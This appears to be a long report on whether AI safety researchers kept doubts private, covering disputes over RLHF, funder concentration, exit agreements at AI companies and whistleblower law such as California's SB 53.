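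Ngo quotes better evidence from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, about the company's early chatbot, Sparrow. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but he concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

Christiano also argued that delay had a downside, even if RLHF did speed things up. If companies avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up in a rush, leaving less time to respond when it mattered most. Researchers call this kind of unused potential an "overhang". For the same reason, he thought it much better for the first transformative AI system to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion.

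Ngo objects that alignment researchers used this argument to excuse speeding up one input to AI after another, each time assuming that some other input would stay scarce. If they speed up all of them, nothing is left to slow AI down later. One commenter replied that the argument had always been about how quickly AI would pass through the dangerous range of ability, not when it would get there. If AI reaches that range sooner, the world will have less computing power at that point, so AI should pass through it more slowly. Sam Marks, who now leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended much of Christiano's reasoning but thought the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

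A third defence is that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. One reply to Christiano's post argued that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would obviously have used RLHF or something equally good. It also conceded that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF had not worked well on GPT-3, which weakens the case for having started so early. Ngo adds that the "someone else" was often another alignment researcher. Irving led Sparrow's development after he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Anthropic presented its first chatbot as alignment research. If they all reasoned that their rivals would do the work anyway, they may have created the race they used to excuse it.

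Marks argues that RLHF was still the right place to start. If a researcher trains a model through debates without having tried RLHF, and the model improves, they can't tell whether the debates helped or whether the model only benefited from human judgements. Ngo replies that, to a first approximation, the next step never came, because Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI systems instead of finding principled ways for people to do it.

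Nobody can rerun the past decade without RLHF, so people can sincerely disagree about its effect. It is therefore risky to assume that someone who makes a weak argument about that effect privately doubts the argument.

### What Ngo says people held back

Ngo's larger complaint is that people at AI companies justified what they wanted to do anyway by appealing to hypothetical alternatives that nobody could check, and that others in the field let them. He attributes this silence to "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and a habit of treating colleagues as mistaken rather than dishonest. As a result, he says, the community never established common knowledge of who was fooling themselves or lying.

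Parts of Ngo's account suggest an open secret or self-deception. He doesn't say that most researchers distrusted OpenAI and thought they were alone, so he isn't quite claiming pluralistic ignorance.

Ngo's most specific testimony concerns a post by the alignment researcher Adam Shimi on criticising OpenAI. When Ngo went back to it in 2026, he found that he had given it a "strong downvote", which on LessWrong counts for more than an ordinary one. He thinks he did so because he feared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI, and he is horrified at how "sycophantic" he was. The vote was recorded at the time, and no one has produced a comparable record in the case of sparse autoencoders. Ngo reconstructed his motive later, however, and he signals his uncertainty about it with "I think".

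In the experiments by Willer and colleagues, people marked down a dissenter in public and were kinder in private. Ngo did the reverse when he downvoted Shimi's critical post. Votes on LessWrong are anonymous, so he wasn't trying to impress anybody, and he does not say that he secretly agreed with Shimi. He seems to have believed that the criticism would do harm. But his vote would have misled other readers just as a public attack would, because it made the post look less popular than it would have been on its merits.

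Ngo also recalls hearing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argue in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress towards AGI would help with safety by reducing an overhang of computing power. He remembers "flinching away" from the thought that he could no longer take such claims at face value. He concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives only when he heard of plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power. Someone who avoids a doubt in this way has no settled doubt to hide, so Ngo might well have said in an anonymous survey in 2022 that he trusted Altman.

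Ngo has a thesis to defend, and he says he no longer treats people's accounts of their own motives as authoritative. This has already led him into one error. He wrote that Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on scaling before co-founding Anthropic, was unwilling to hold back even the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. Commenters replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from his position as team leader and senior author, and retracted the claim, though he still suspected the source was being too generous. Ngo's statements about what he did and felt are much stronger evidence than his statements about what other people were thinking.

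Readers also pointed out that Ngo has incentives of his own. By 2026, attacks on AI companies were popular on LessWrong, and one commenter thought Ngo now had more status there than he'd had as an OpenAI employee. Ngo acknowledged that he was recommending sacrifices while in a comfortable position himself, with money and prestige he owed partly to OpenAI.

### What critics had already published

Ngo names only a handful of public discussions of the subject before ChatGPT. The earliest is *Should AI Be Open?*, which the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. OpenAI planned to share its technology widely. Alexander thought this made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but he expected it to improve quickly and to be very hard to control without preparation.

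Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI Makes Humanity Less Safe* (2017) described how people worried about superintelligence had asked for work on aligning AI before anyone rushed to make it more powerful, and argued that OpenAI was a step in the wrong direction. Ngo recommends reading the comments on this post and on Shimi's to see how strongly the community resisted. Public resistance doesn't establish that people kept doubts to themselves, though, because those who argue against a critic may simply disagree.

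The other side of the argument was public too. In *Common Misconceptions About OpenAI* (2022), Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher who had helped build a forerunner of ChatGPT, denied that the company's leaders dismissed existential risk. But he confirmed that most of its researchers worked on capabilities, and wrote that the company should focus more on alignment. One commenter complained that nobody at OpenAI had ever publicly explained why RLHF, with AI helping the human judges, should be enough to safely train systems that could then solve alignment.

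The fear of alienating OpenAI had some basis. In another exchange on the forum, Hilton apologised for a comment that had come across as a threat to "disengage from the alignment community because of critical rhetoric". He said he had meant other OpenAI employees, not himself, and was worried about a further breakdown in communication with the companies that might one day have to implement alignment solutions. Someone who kept quiet to avoid that breakdown may have done so because they valued access more than one more critical post, rather than out of cowardice.

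Some prominent critics were both frank and polite. After OpenAI published its alignment plan in 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote on behalf of his colleagues Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They disagreed with the plan, which they summed up as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but strongly supported the decision to publish it.

Criticism became blunter after ChatGPT's release, and Habryka's came within two months. In 2023, a commenter on *Linkpost: Scott Alexander Reacts to OpenAI's Latest Post* wrote that the AI safety community "has created the AGI race", and another urged effective altruists to give up their close ties to the industry. Doubts about whether RLHF would work on very capable systems were never hidden, and doubts about its effect on the pace of AI were widely available from early 2023. Ngo's account best fits the years before then, and accusations against named people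 rather than methods.

### Doubts voiced only inside the companies

Several replies to Ngo describe criticism that colleagues heard but outsiders did not. In 2021, some alignment researchers at OpenAI were working on WebGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, which let a language model look things up online. They justified the work partly by arguing that a model with access to sources would be more honest. A commenter who had been on the company's reinforcement learning team, apparently Leo Gao, remembered telling everyone involved that this was obviously a poor reason to expect the work to help with safety. He didn't feel that Ngo's description of motivated reasoning applied to him.

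Ngo gives a similar account of Christiano, who told him that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI, but could find no public criticism of the company from his time there, only an endorsement of its safety team. Because outsiders respected Christiano, they took his presence as a point in favour of OpenAI's plans. Of the cases Ngo describes, this is the clearest one in which keeping a doubt private could have misled other researchers.

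A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff described more direct pressure. From 2018, the company monitored what staff said in public. If someone asked a researcher about existential risk, the approved reply was roughly that such alarmism came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design. Changing this took months of internal campaigning. The resistance came from middle managers who didn't realise that AGI might be near, not from senior leaders. Even in 2026, the commenter felt too well trained in caution to say much about relations with other companies. These rules concerned the dangers of AI in general, but a researcher who couldn't discuss those freely could hardly have published an attack on the company's alignment strategy.

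Marks gave a different reason for staying out of such arguments. His policy is to write publicly about technical questions he knows well and not to denounce or cheer for any group, so that readers can take his words at face value. But in the same thread he advised people who want to improve the world against working to speed up their favourite AI company, and warned that company staff might mislead them about careers.

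In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Discussing the possibility of humanity permanently losing control of AI in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Ngo took the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies, and resigned his membership of Constellation, a Berkeley research centre where he considered Christiano's views the biggest influence. Ngo's interpretation seems too strong, given what Christiano had just written about the industry. But commenters noted that Christiano had softened his tone because of the role, and it emerged in the same discussion that he had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left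 and never mentioned it publicly. One commenter thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice in exchange for influence, as long as others stay independent, while another replied that it was crazy to have to choose.

### Who gets heard

Jan Kulveit, who runs the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, thought that Ngo had underestimated how much people lose by acting on their doubts. "The point is you get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he wrote in reply to Ngo. At a retreat in early 2023, Kulveit's group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their thinking. The group decided not to publish and went back to theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has improved since 2026.

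Kulveit's other example was Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for standing up to OpenAI. People listen to Kokotajlo partly because he used to work there. A more far-sighted version of him would have refused the job, and few people would have heard of him. Ngo agreed that this was a problem, but thought groups that reward restraint would achieve more in the long run, even if they stayed small.

If Kulveit is right, researchers in the field are unaware of many of the people with the strongest doubts, because those people have turned down the jobs and withheld the papers that would have made them visible.

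Two commenters then disagreed about whom the community respects. One was sure that it respects people with careers at AI companies far more than MIRI researchers such as Scott Garrabrant. Habryka replied that the people around him respected Garrabrant highly and saw having worked at an AI company as a serious blemish. The first commenter conceded that their impression might be wrong. It was based partly on a YouTube search that found a great many talks and interviews with Ngo and very few with Garrabrant. A third person suggested that both were right about different parts of the field.

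This exchange is the closest the thread comes to showing that people underestimate their colleagues' doubts, but it is only an anecdote. Ngo gives no figures on how many researchers had doubts or how many they thought had them. In the best available data, from AE Studio's 2024 survey, alignment researchers instead overestimated how hostile their peers were to work that advances capabilities, so a researcher who objected to RLHF on those grounds may have had fewer allies than they imagined. Ngo's testimony therefore supports only one of the three conditions for pluralistic ignorance, that people withheld criticism, and it mainly concerns criticism of companies and their leaders.

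Ngo wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to say so when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. *Pragmatisation is the Way Forward*, a reply from September 2026, agrees that the field was politically naive but considers this remedy naive too. It recommends leaving better norms to the field's intellectual wing while other people work with governments, insurers and investors on enforceable rules. It argues that even a flawed regulator has more influence than a blog post written under better norms. For example, if a survey had shown in 2023 that most alignment researchers regretted RLHF, some of them might have changed jobs, but companies would still have had strong commercial reasons to use it.

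## Career and funding costs: the reception of "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published "Democratising Risk", a critique of existential risk research, the field they both worked in. They reported that senior colleagues had tried to stop them, largely for fear of offending the field's funders. Several funders replied that they welcomed such criticism. The paper was about the field's ethics and methods rather than any alignment agenda, but many alignment researchers depend on the same funders.

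### What the paper argued

Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered by far the most influential school of thought in the field. The approach combines three views. Transhumanism holds that going beyond present human biology has value. Total utilitarianism aims for the greatest possible sum of well-being, and so counts the existence of more happy people as a gain. Strong longtermism holds that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the very distant future.

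Much of this goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran Cremer's institute. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". By that definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a fair, sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major technological progress are both existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would put the two in the same category. They objected that a field concerned with everybody's future relied on a moral outlook that few people share, though they did not claim to have refuted the approach. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and to let the public deliberate about policy.

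"Democratising Risk" listed the field's funders in a footnote. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had by then given over $14 million to Cremer's institute and $196 million for work on risks from AI. Cremer and Kemp thought Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, strongly echoed the approach they were attacking.

### What only the authors report

Cremer described the paper's history in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). The published text was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Many had been helpful, including some who disagreed. Others had accused Cremer and Kemp of lacking rigour or having bad intentions. Cremer wrote that the two had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in arguments over whether to publish, whether funders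 would turn against them and their institutes, and whether the people they criticised would be upset.

Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the community already welcomed criticism. According to Cremer, the same reviewers then tried to prevent the paper's publication. Senior scholars said in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added that she and Kemp didn't know whether this fear was justified.

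By the time the post appeared, many effective altruists had thanked them privately for "standing in the firing line". Some said they had reached the same conclusions independently but did not want their names connected with them.

Nobody else can check these parts of the story because Cremer and Kemp withheld names to protect people's privacy. One commenter also asked what "tried to prevent" meant, since it could cover anything from friendly advice to a threat. If the account is accurate, some people kept their doubts to themselves, but it is unclear how common those doubts were. "Many" could mean ten people or a hundred, and people who agree with a controversial paper are the most likely to write to its authors. Cremer also did not say whether her correspondents had thought they were alone in their doubts.

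Émile Torres's involvement may also have contributed to the hostility. Torres, one of longtermism's fiercest opponents, later said that they had co-written an earlier version of the paper. Cremer replied that this was a very early draft, that she and Kemp had ended the collaboration because they wanted a different tone and content, and that the reviewers she was describing had not known about the collaboration.

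### How funders and other researchers answered

William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, wrote that he was sorry to hear what had happened and offered to help find money for in-depth critical work. Another grantmaker said the paper would not count as a "black mark" against its authors or their institutes. Someone replying for Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Adam Gleave, an alignment researcher who recommended grants, said he would count well-argued criticism of orthodox views strongly in an applicant's favour.

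A funder who did hold a grudge would probably have said the same in public. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who was about to join Open Philanthropy, made claims that were easier to check. Cremer's institute had received a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants while employing dozens of researchers with different views. Kemp's institute had apparently received none since 2015, so there was no grant to cut. The commenter had also spent a lot of time looking for a proven case of retaliation against a critic and had not found one.

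Cremer agreed that she had seen no good evidence for the senior scholars' fear, and said that her own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. She worried that people lower down, who had influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding, believed in the threat and acted on it. If she is right, they were enforcing a rule that the funders rejected. This would be a mistake about how much criticism funders tolerate, not about how many colleagues share a doubt, but it could keep doubters just as quiet.

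One commenter found "Democratising Risk" poorly argued, asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined", and said that researchers who keep producing bad criticism should eventually lose their grants. The same commenter admitted that this would be difficult to judge, because a funder who believes in an approach has to decide whether an attack on it is bad or just unwelcome, and will tend to find such attacks unconvincing. Others replied that funders should judge the rigour of the work, not its conclusions.

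Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished *Democratising Risk* as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. Neither has reported losing a grant because of it, though both may have lost opportunities they never heard about.

### Why a small risk can be enough

In 2023, Ozzie Gooen, who runs a research organisation that tries to improve the evaluation of longtermist projects, described who in effective altruism is uncomfortable criticising whom. He had done some grantmaking and knew many funders personally, but they still made him nervous. There are only a few of them, and their opinions seem highly correlated, so upsetting one can feel like a lifetime ban from nearly every senior position.

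Gooen gives the example of an employee with a pleasant boss. An honest criticism might carry a 3% chance of resentment, the boss might hide the resentment and act on it later, and the employee would gain very little by speaking. Suppose that a funder's resentment would cost a researcher two years of paid work. The expected cost of criticising is then

0.03 × 24 months = 0.72 months

or about three weeks. Now suppose that the criticism has a 5% chance of saving other people 100 months of wasted work. The expected benefit is five months, about seven times the cost, so the field should want the researcher to speak. But the benefit goes to other people. Unless the researcher expects at least three weeks' worth of credit for the criticism, or cares enough about the field to accept the loss, they will say nothing. Everybody else with the same doubt faces the same calculation.

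This is worse when funders' opinions are correlated. Say a researcher needs only one of five funders, and each has a 3% chance of resenting the criticism. The chance that all five resent it is 0.03⁵, or about one in 41 million, if their reactions are independent, but 3% if they always share an opinion.

The fear is also hard to test. In Gooen's experience, funders very rarely criticise an organisation in public, and show disapproval mainly by not funding it. A 2026 round by the small grantmaking project grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications. At that rate, a critic who thought there was a 3% chance they had been secretly blacklisted should raise that estimate only to 3.2% after a rejection, because nearly everyone is rejected anyway. Critics therefore can't learn from a rejection whether they have been punished, and people who stay silent never find out whether speaking would have been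 safe.

Gooen thinks friendship also discourages criticism. When the charity evaluator GiveWell began, its staff were not friends with the leaders of the charities they assessed, whereas people who might assess longtermist organisations go to the same conferences as the people they would be assessing. Funders have another reason to stay silent, because publicly criticising someone who depends on their money can look like bullying. Researchers may therefore never hear a funder's serious doubts about their agenda.

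In the comments under Cremer's post, Michael Plant, a philosopher who wanted effective altruists to pay more attention to happiness and mental health, said that GiveWell's staff had more or less dismissed his arguments for six years. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy replied that he, at least, had read the research and Plant's posts, and disagreed on the substance. Plant answered that it would have been really helpful to hear that at the time. Muehlhauser has also complained, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, of a growing number of misconceptions about what his team funds and why.

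### People who saw less of a problem

One early reviewer of Gooen's essay did not believe that discomfort was a problem. A commenter who had often criticised parts of effective altruism thought people make this mistake because they feel free to speak and see others doing so. The commenter knew many people who found longtermism implausible but had decided, rationally in the commenter's view, that it wasn't smart to say so. Anyone judging by public statements would take these people for supporters, or at least for people with no opinion.

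The blogger behind *Ineffective Altruism*, a blog devoted to criticising the movement, had a better experience. Effective altruists regularly invited the blogger to speak at their events, and many read the posts in full and preferred the more rigorous ones. The blogger found them more open and tolerant towards critics than many other communities, including highly educated and intellectually serious ones. The blogger also admitted to being frightened at times and to choosing words so that people would listen, and declined to speak for critics in other positions.

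Gooen made an exception for AI safety, where he saw many candid discussions of strategies and research directions, though public evaluation of longtermist organisations was rare. If that is right, a researcher can safely write that a method doesn't work, but would hesitate to write that a particular team should lose its funding. The two criticisms are hard to separate when one or two teams do most of the work on an agenda.

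### Criticism of alignment agendas on the record

*What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, a 2024 series of interviews with 17 AI safety experts, offers a rough test. The interviewer asked about the field's past and present errors and published many of the answers under the experts' names. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments. Adrià Garriga-Alonso named several theoretical programmes he expected to be of little use for safety, including independent researcher John Wentworth's. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's earlier theoretical work, saying that nobody then had capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Five interviewees thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, said that the AI safety community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

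The interviewees were willing to speak bluntly, but the agendas they attacked were mostly theoretical, and theory was the least popular kind of alignment work in AE Studio's survey the same year. According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, a summary of the series, mechanistic interpretability was among the directions that most excited them. That enthusiasm may have been sincere. The interviews would have been a better test of whether people voice their doubts if an interviewee had doubted a popular agenda, whether or not they said so.

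The counts are also minimums ("nine" means at least nine), because the interviewer did not put every criticism to every person. As one reader pointed out, nobody knows what the others thought. A commenter on another part of the series, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, objected that many of the interviewees were close allies or grantees of Open Philanthropy. If so, the sample left out some of the people with the most reason to complain about funders, though it also suggests that closeness to a funder doesn't stop people from criticising the field.

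Four interviewees complained that people in the field don't think enough for themselves. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring", in which case they have no doubts to hide.

In late 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quoted Dan Hendrycks, who attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". The academic researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe had made a similar point about funding more lightly in 2024, when they listed reasons for working on it: students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and "There is free pizza." Money can make an agenda grow in this way even if nobody is hiding doubts, because people who are unsure what to work on tend to go where the jobs are.

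The article also describes close ties between funders and researchers. Many live, work and socialise in the same few places, and some are married to each other. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith.

### How concentrated the money is

Manifund, which itself makes grants, estimates in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) how much each major funder gives to AI safety. The table shows these estimates as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

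| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,850 |

Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. These shares are approximate because the totals count some money twice, when one funder gives to another. Coefficient's billion for 2026 also covers all catastrophic risks, so its share of AI safety funding is probably somewhat lower.

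A longer list of funders also doesn't guarantee more independent opinions. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, is paying $29 million of the roughly $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn is paying the rest. Coefficient is attracting other donors, which its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives as the reason for its new name. More donors make Coefficient less dependent on Moskovitz, but applicants still have to convince the same staff.

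The funders' fortunes may also rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of money invested in AI. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the next wave of donations depended on AI companies selling shares to the public, which Anthropic has since done. Donations from wealthy employees of AI companies could end Coefficient's dominance, but they could also make it more awkward to criticise the research agendas of the companies that made the donors rich.

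### Critics who lost or kept support

According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled the rest of a grant to the researcher Wentworth in October 2026, citing public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The notice, as Manifund quotes it, does not describe the statements, so it is not evidence that Wentworth lost the money for criticising a research agenda. It does show that a funder will sometimes react to a grantee's public speech, which other grantees may remember even if their own circumstances are very different.

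There seems to be no comparable known case of an alignment researcher losing a grant for doubting an agenda. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reported the dismissal of three employees, who warned of a chilling effect on other staff rather than on grantees. Jan Kulveit's group had trouble raising money after it turned away from work that might make AI more capable, but that trouble came from acting on a doubt, and nobody has suggested that funders were punishing the group for voicing one.

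Several critics have kept their standing or gained influence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Ngo, who have attacked popular approaches to alignment, now help evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons, a new funding scheme that expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. That is only about 2% of the money in the table for 2026, and the donors make the final decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund consults an advisory panel that includes Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety and Gleave's FAR.AI. Transformer published its criticism of the field's insularity while Coefficient was its main funder, and mentioned the funding in the article.

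All of these critics were already well known or had an organisation behind them. A newcomer who depends on a first grant has more to lose, and an editor would be less likely to notice if they lost it. An anonymous group of effective altruists argued in 2023 that examples of suppressed criticism are so rare because people who are afraid don't publish. That may be true, but examples would also be rare in a community where nobody was afraid.

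A survey could help separate the two. Gooen suggested asking people in each group how comfortable they feel criticising each of the others, and tried this with quick polls of his Twitter followers, which he described as obviously very biased. A survey of alignment researchers would also need to ask whether they had ever held back a doubt about an agenda, and what they thought a funder would have done if they had voiced it. Funders could answer the last question too, and anonymous answers would be more convincing than the public assurances they gave Cremer and Kemp.

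## What safety staff at AI companies can say in public

An AI company can require its staff's silence by contract, review their papers before publication and decide who talks to journalists. These controls are more direct than a funder's power to turn down a critic's next application. If they keep company researchers from voicing their doubts, the rest of the field will hear mainly from staff who approve of what their company is doing.

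### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

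OpenAI backed down within days. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise and said it would drop it from its standard exit paperwork.

The secrecy of former employees' promises not to criticise OpenAI probably misled outsiders more than the promises themselves did. A reader who doesn't know about such a promise may take a former employee's silence, which they could otherwise disregard, for approval. Paul Christiano's agreement, for example, became widely known only in 2026, more than five years after he left OpenAI.

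Anthropic had used similar terms on a smaller scale. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that some severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. Some agreements were also unclear about whether signers could reveal these clauses, he said. The clauses did not put vested equity at risk. McCandlish said that Anthropic was removing them, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

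In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The signatories asked companies to give up non-disparagement terms that covered concerns about risk, to set up an anonymous reporting channel, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They also asked for a "culture of open criticism", in which staff could raise such concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.

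That last demand would cover a researcher who thinks the company's alignment plan will fail to control future systems, because the letter listed loss of control as a risk. It would be harder to apply it to someone who only thinks a colleague's method is a waste of time.

### What whistleblower law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, which was little use to the letter's signatories because the risks they feared mostly didn't involve breaking the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, goes further. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report that the company has broken the act's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as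 a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control.

An interpretability researcher who says sparse autoencoders are a dead end isn't reporting a danger or a violation, so SB 53 doesn't protect them. Someone who expects the safeguards on the company's next model to fail has a stronger claim to protection, if they have reasonable cause to connect the failure to a specific danger. Many doubts about alignment agendas fall between these two cases. For example, a researcher may think scalable oversight will stop working on systems that nobody has built yet, and a court could easily find that concern too general to qualify.

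The act protects a report only if it goes to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect employees who tell the press, the public or an ordinary teammate, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests. An official could therefore learn about a danger without other researchers finding out that a colleague shares their doubts. From January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature an anonymised yearly summary of the reports, which might show roughly how many there are.

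SB 53 also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If executives publicly vouched for a safety method they privately thought useless, an employee who knew this might be able to report it as a violation, but disagreeing with executives' sincere optimism would not be grounds for a report.

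The act gives substantial help to employees whose reports qualify. Large companies must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed whom the act protects and weakened its safeguards. The act also may not last, because federal law takes precedence over it and a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

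The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal proposal, is broader than SB 53 and has no 50-person threshold. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from the office of Senator Chris Coons, describes it as covering reports of lawbreaking and of failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and the National Whistleblower Center notes that no employment contract could waive these rights. But a researcher with doubts about an agenda would still have to describe a danger, and the bill is mainly meant to help people go to the government.

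As of June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page *S. 1792* showed no action on the bill beyond its referral to a Senate committee 13 months earlier. Its sponsors then proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass and strengthen the original bill.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act itself. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities did not act on an earlier report. But it only covers suspected breaches of the law, and pursuing an unpromising research agenda doesn't break the law.

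### The 2025 appeal for public statements

The law protects little ordinary criticism, so what staff say depends largely on what their employers and colleagues will tolerate. In September 2025, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau (who posts as Ishual) published an appeal on LessWrong to people at AI companies who privately thought the race to build superhuman AI was unacceptably dangerous. They asked these people to say publicly that they would prefer a ban on AGI, even if they stayed in their jobs. The appeal was about a ban rather than the merits of a research agenda, but the replies show in unusual detail how safety staff decide what to say.

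Bagiński and Buteau compared the situation to a stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a rabbit alone. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who isn't sure the others will turn up goes after a rabbit. The stag is an international agreement to stop, and the rabbit is making one company's part in the race slightly safer. Even if most safety staff wanted an agreement, none of them could count on the others until their shared preference was common knowledge, which private conversations can't achieve.

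Bagiński and Buteau also wanted outsiders to praise employees who spoke out, and to be deeply sceptical about the motives of those who joined a company and kept quiet. They argued that a silent employee can let people with opposite views each assume that the employee agrees with them. Buteau described many conversations with friends who would privately have preferred an agreement but feared losing face with colleagues, or perhaps losing their jobs. He merged these conversations into a single anonymised dialogue, so readers cannot tell how many friends there were or how typical they are.

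Several AI company employees were willing to state their concerns publicly. Leo Gao of OpenAI said he had been "repeatedly loud and explicit" that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe seemed really bad. Someone who worked on capabilities at Anthropic went further and wrote that a global moratorium lasting a few decades would be a substantial improvement. This person regularly said such things at work and did not find that it hurt them socially, but thought that people at AI companies were generally "a bit cagier and less blunt" than they should be.

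Others disagreed with the statement itself. An OpenAI employee thought the odds that superintelligence would kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades were "tiny" and opposed a pause, though they would support banning dangerous kinds of superintelligence in advance. Another commenter opposed a ban but wanted OpenAI and its rivals to have a culture in which Gao could call for one. A third supported international coordination but feared that calling for a pause too early would use up political support that might matter more later.

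Nanda made the most detailed case against speaking out. He doubted that a ban was politically feasible, and he did not think alignment was so hard that every current approach was doomed. He expected that if he made the statement anyway, either nobody would notice or it would annoy people inside the company whom he hoped to influence. He worried that senior figures might come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. He thought company-wide chat channels or a widely shared internal memo would do more good. He also asked readers to consider that he might simply disagree with them, before they concluded that his employer had corrupted him.

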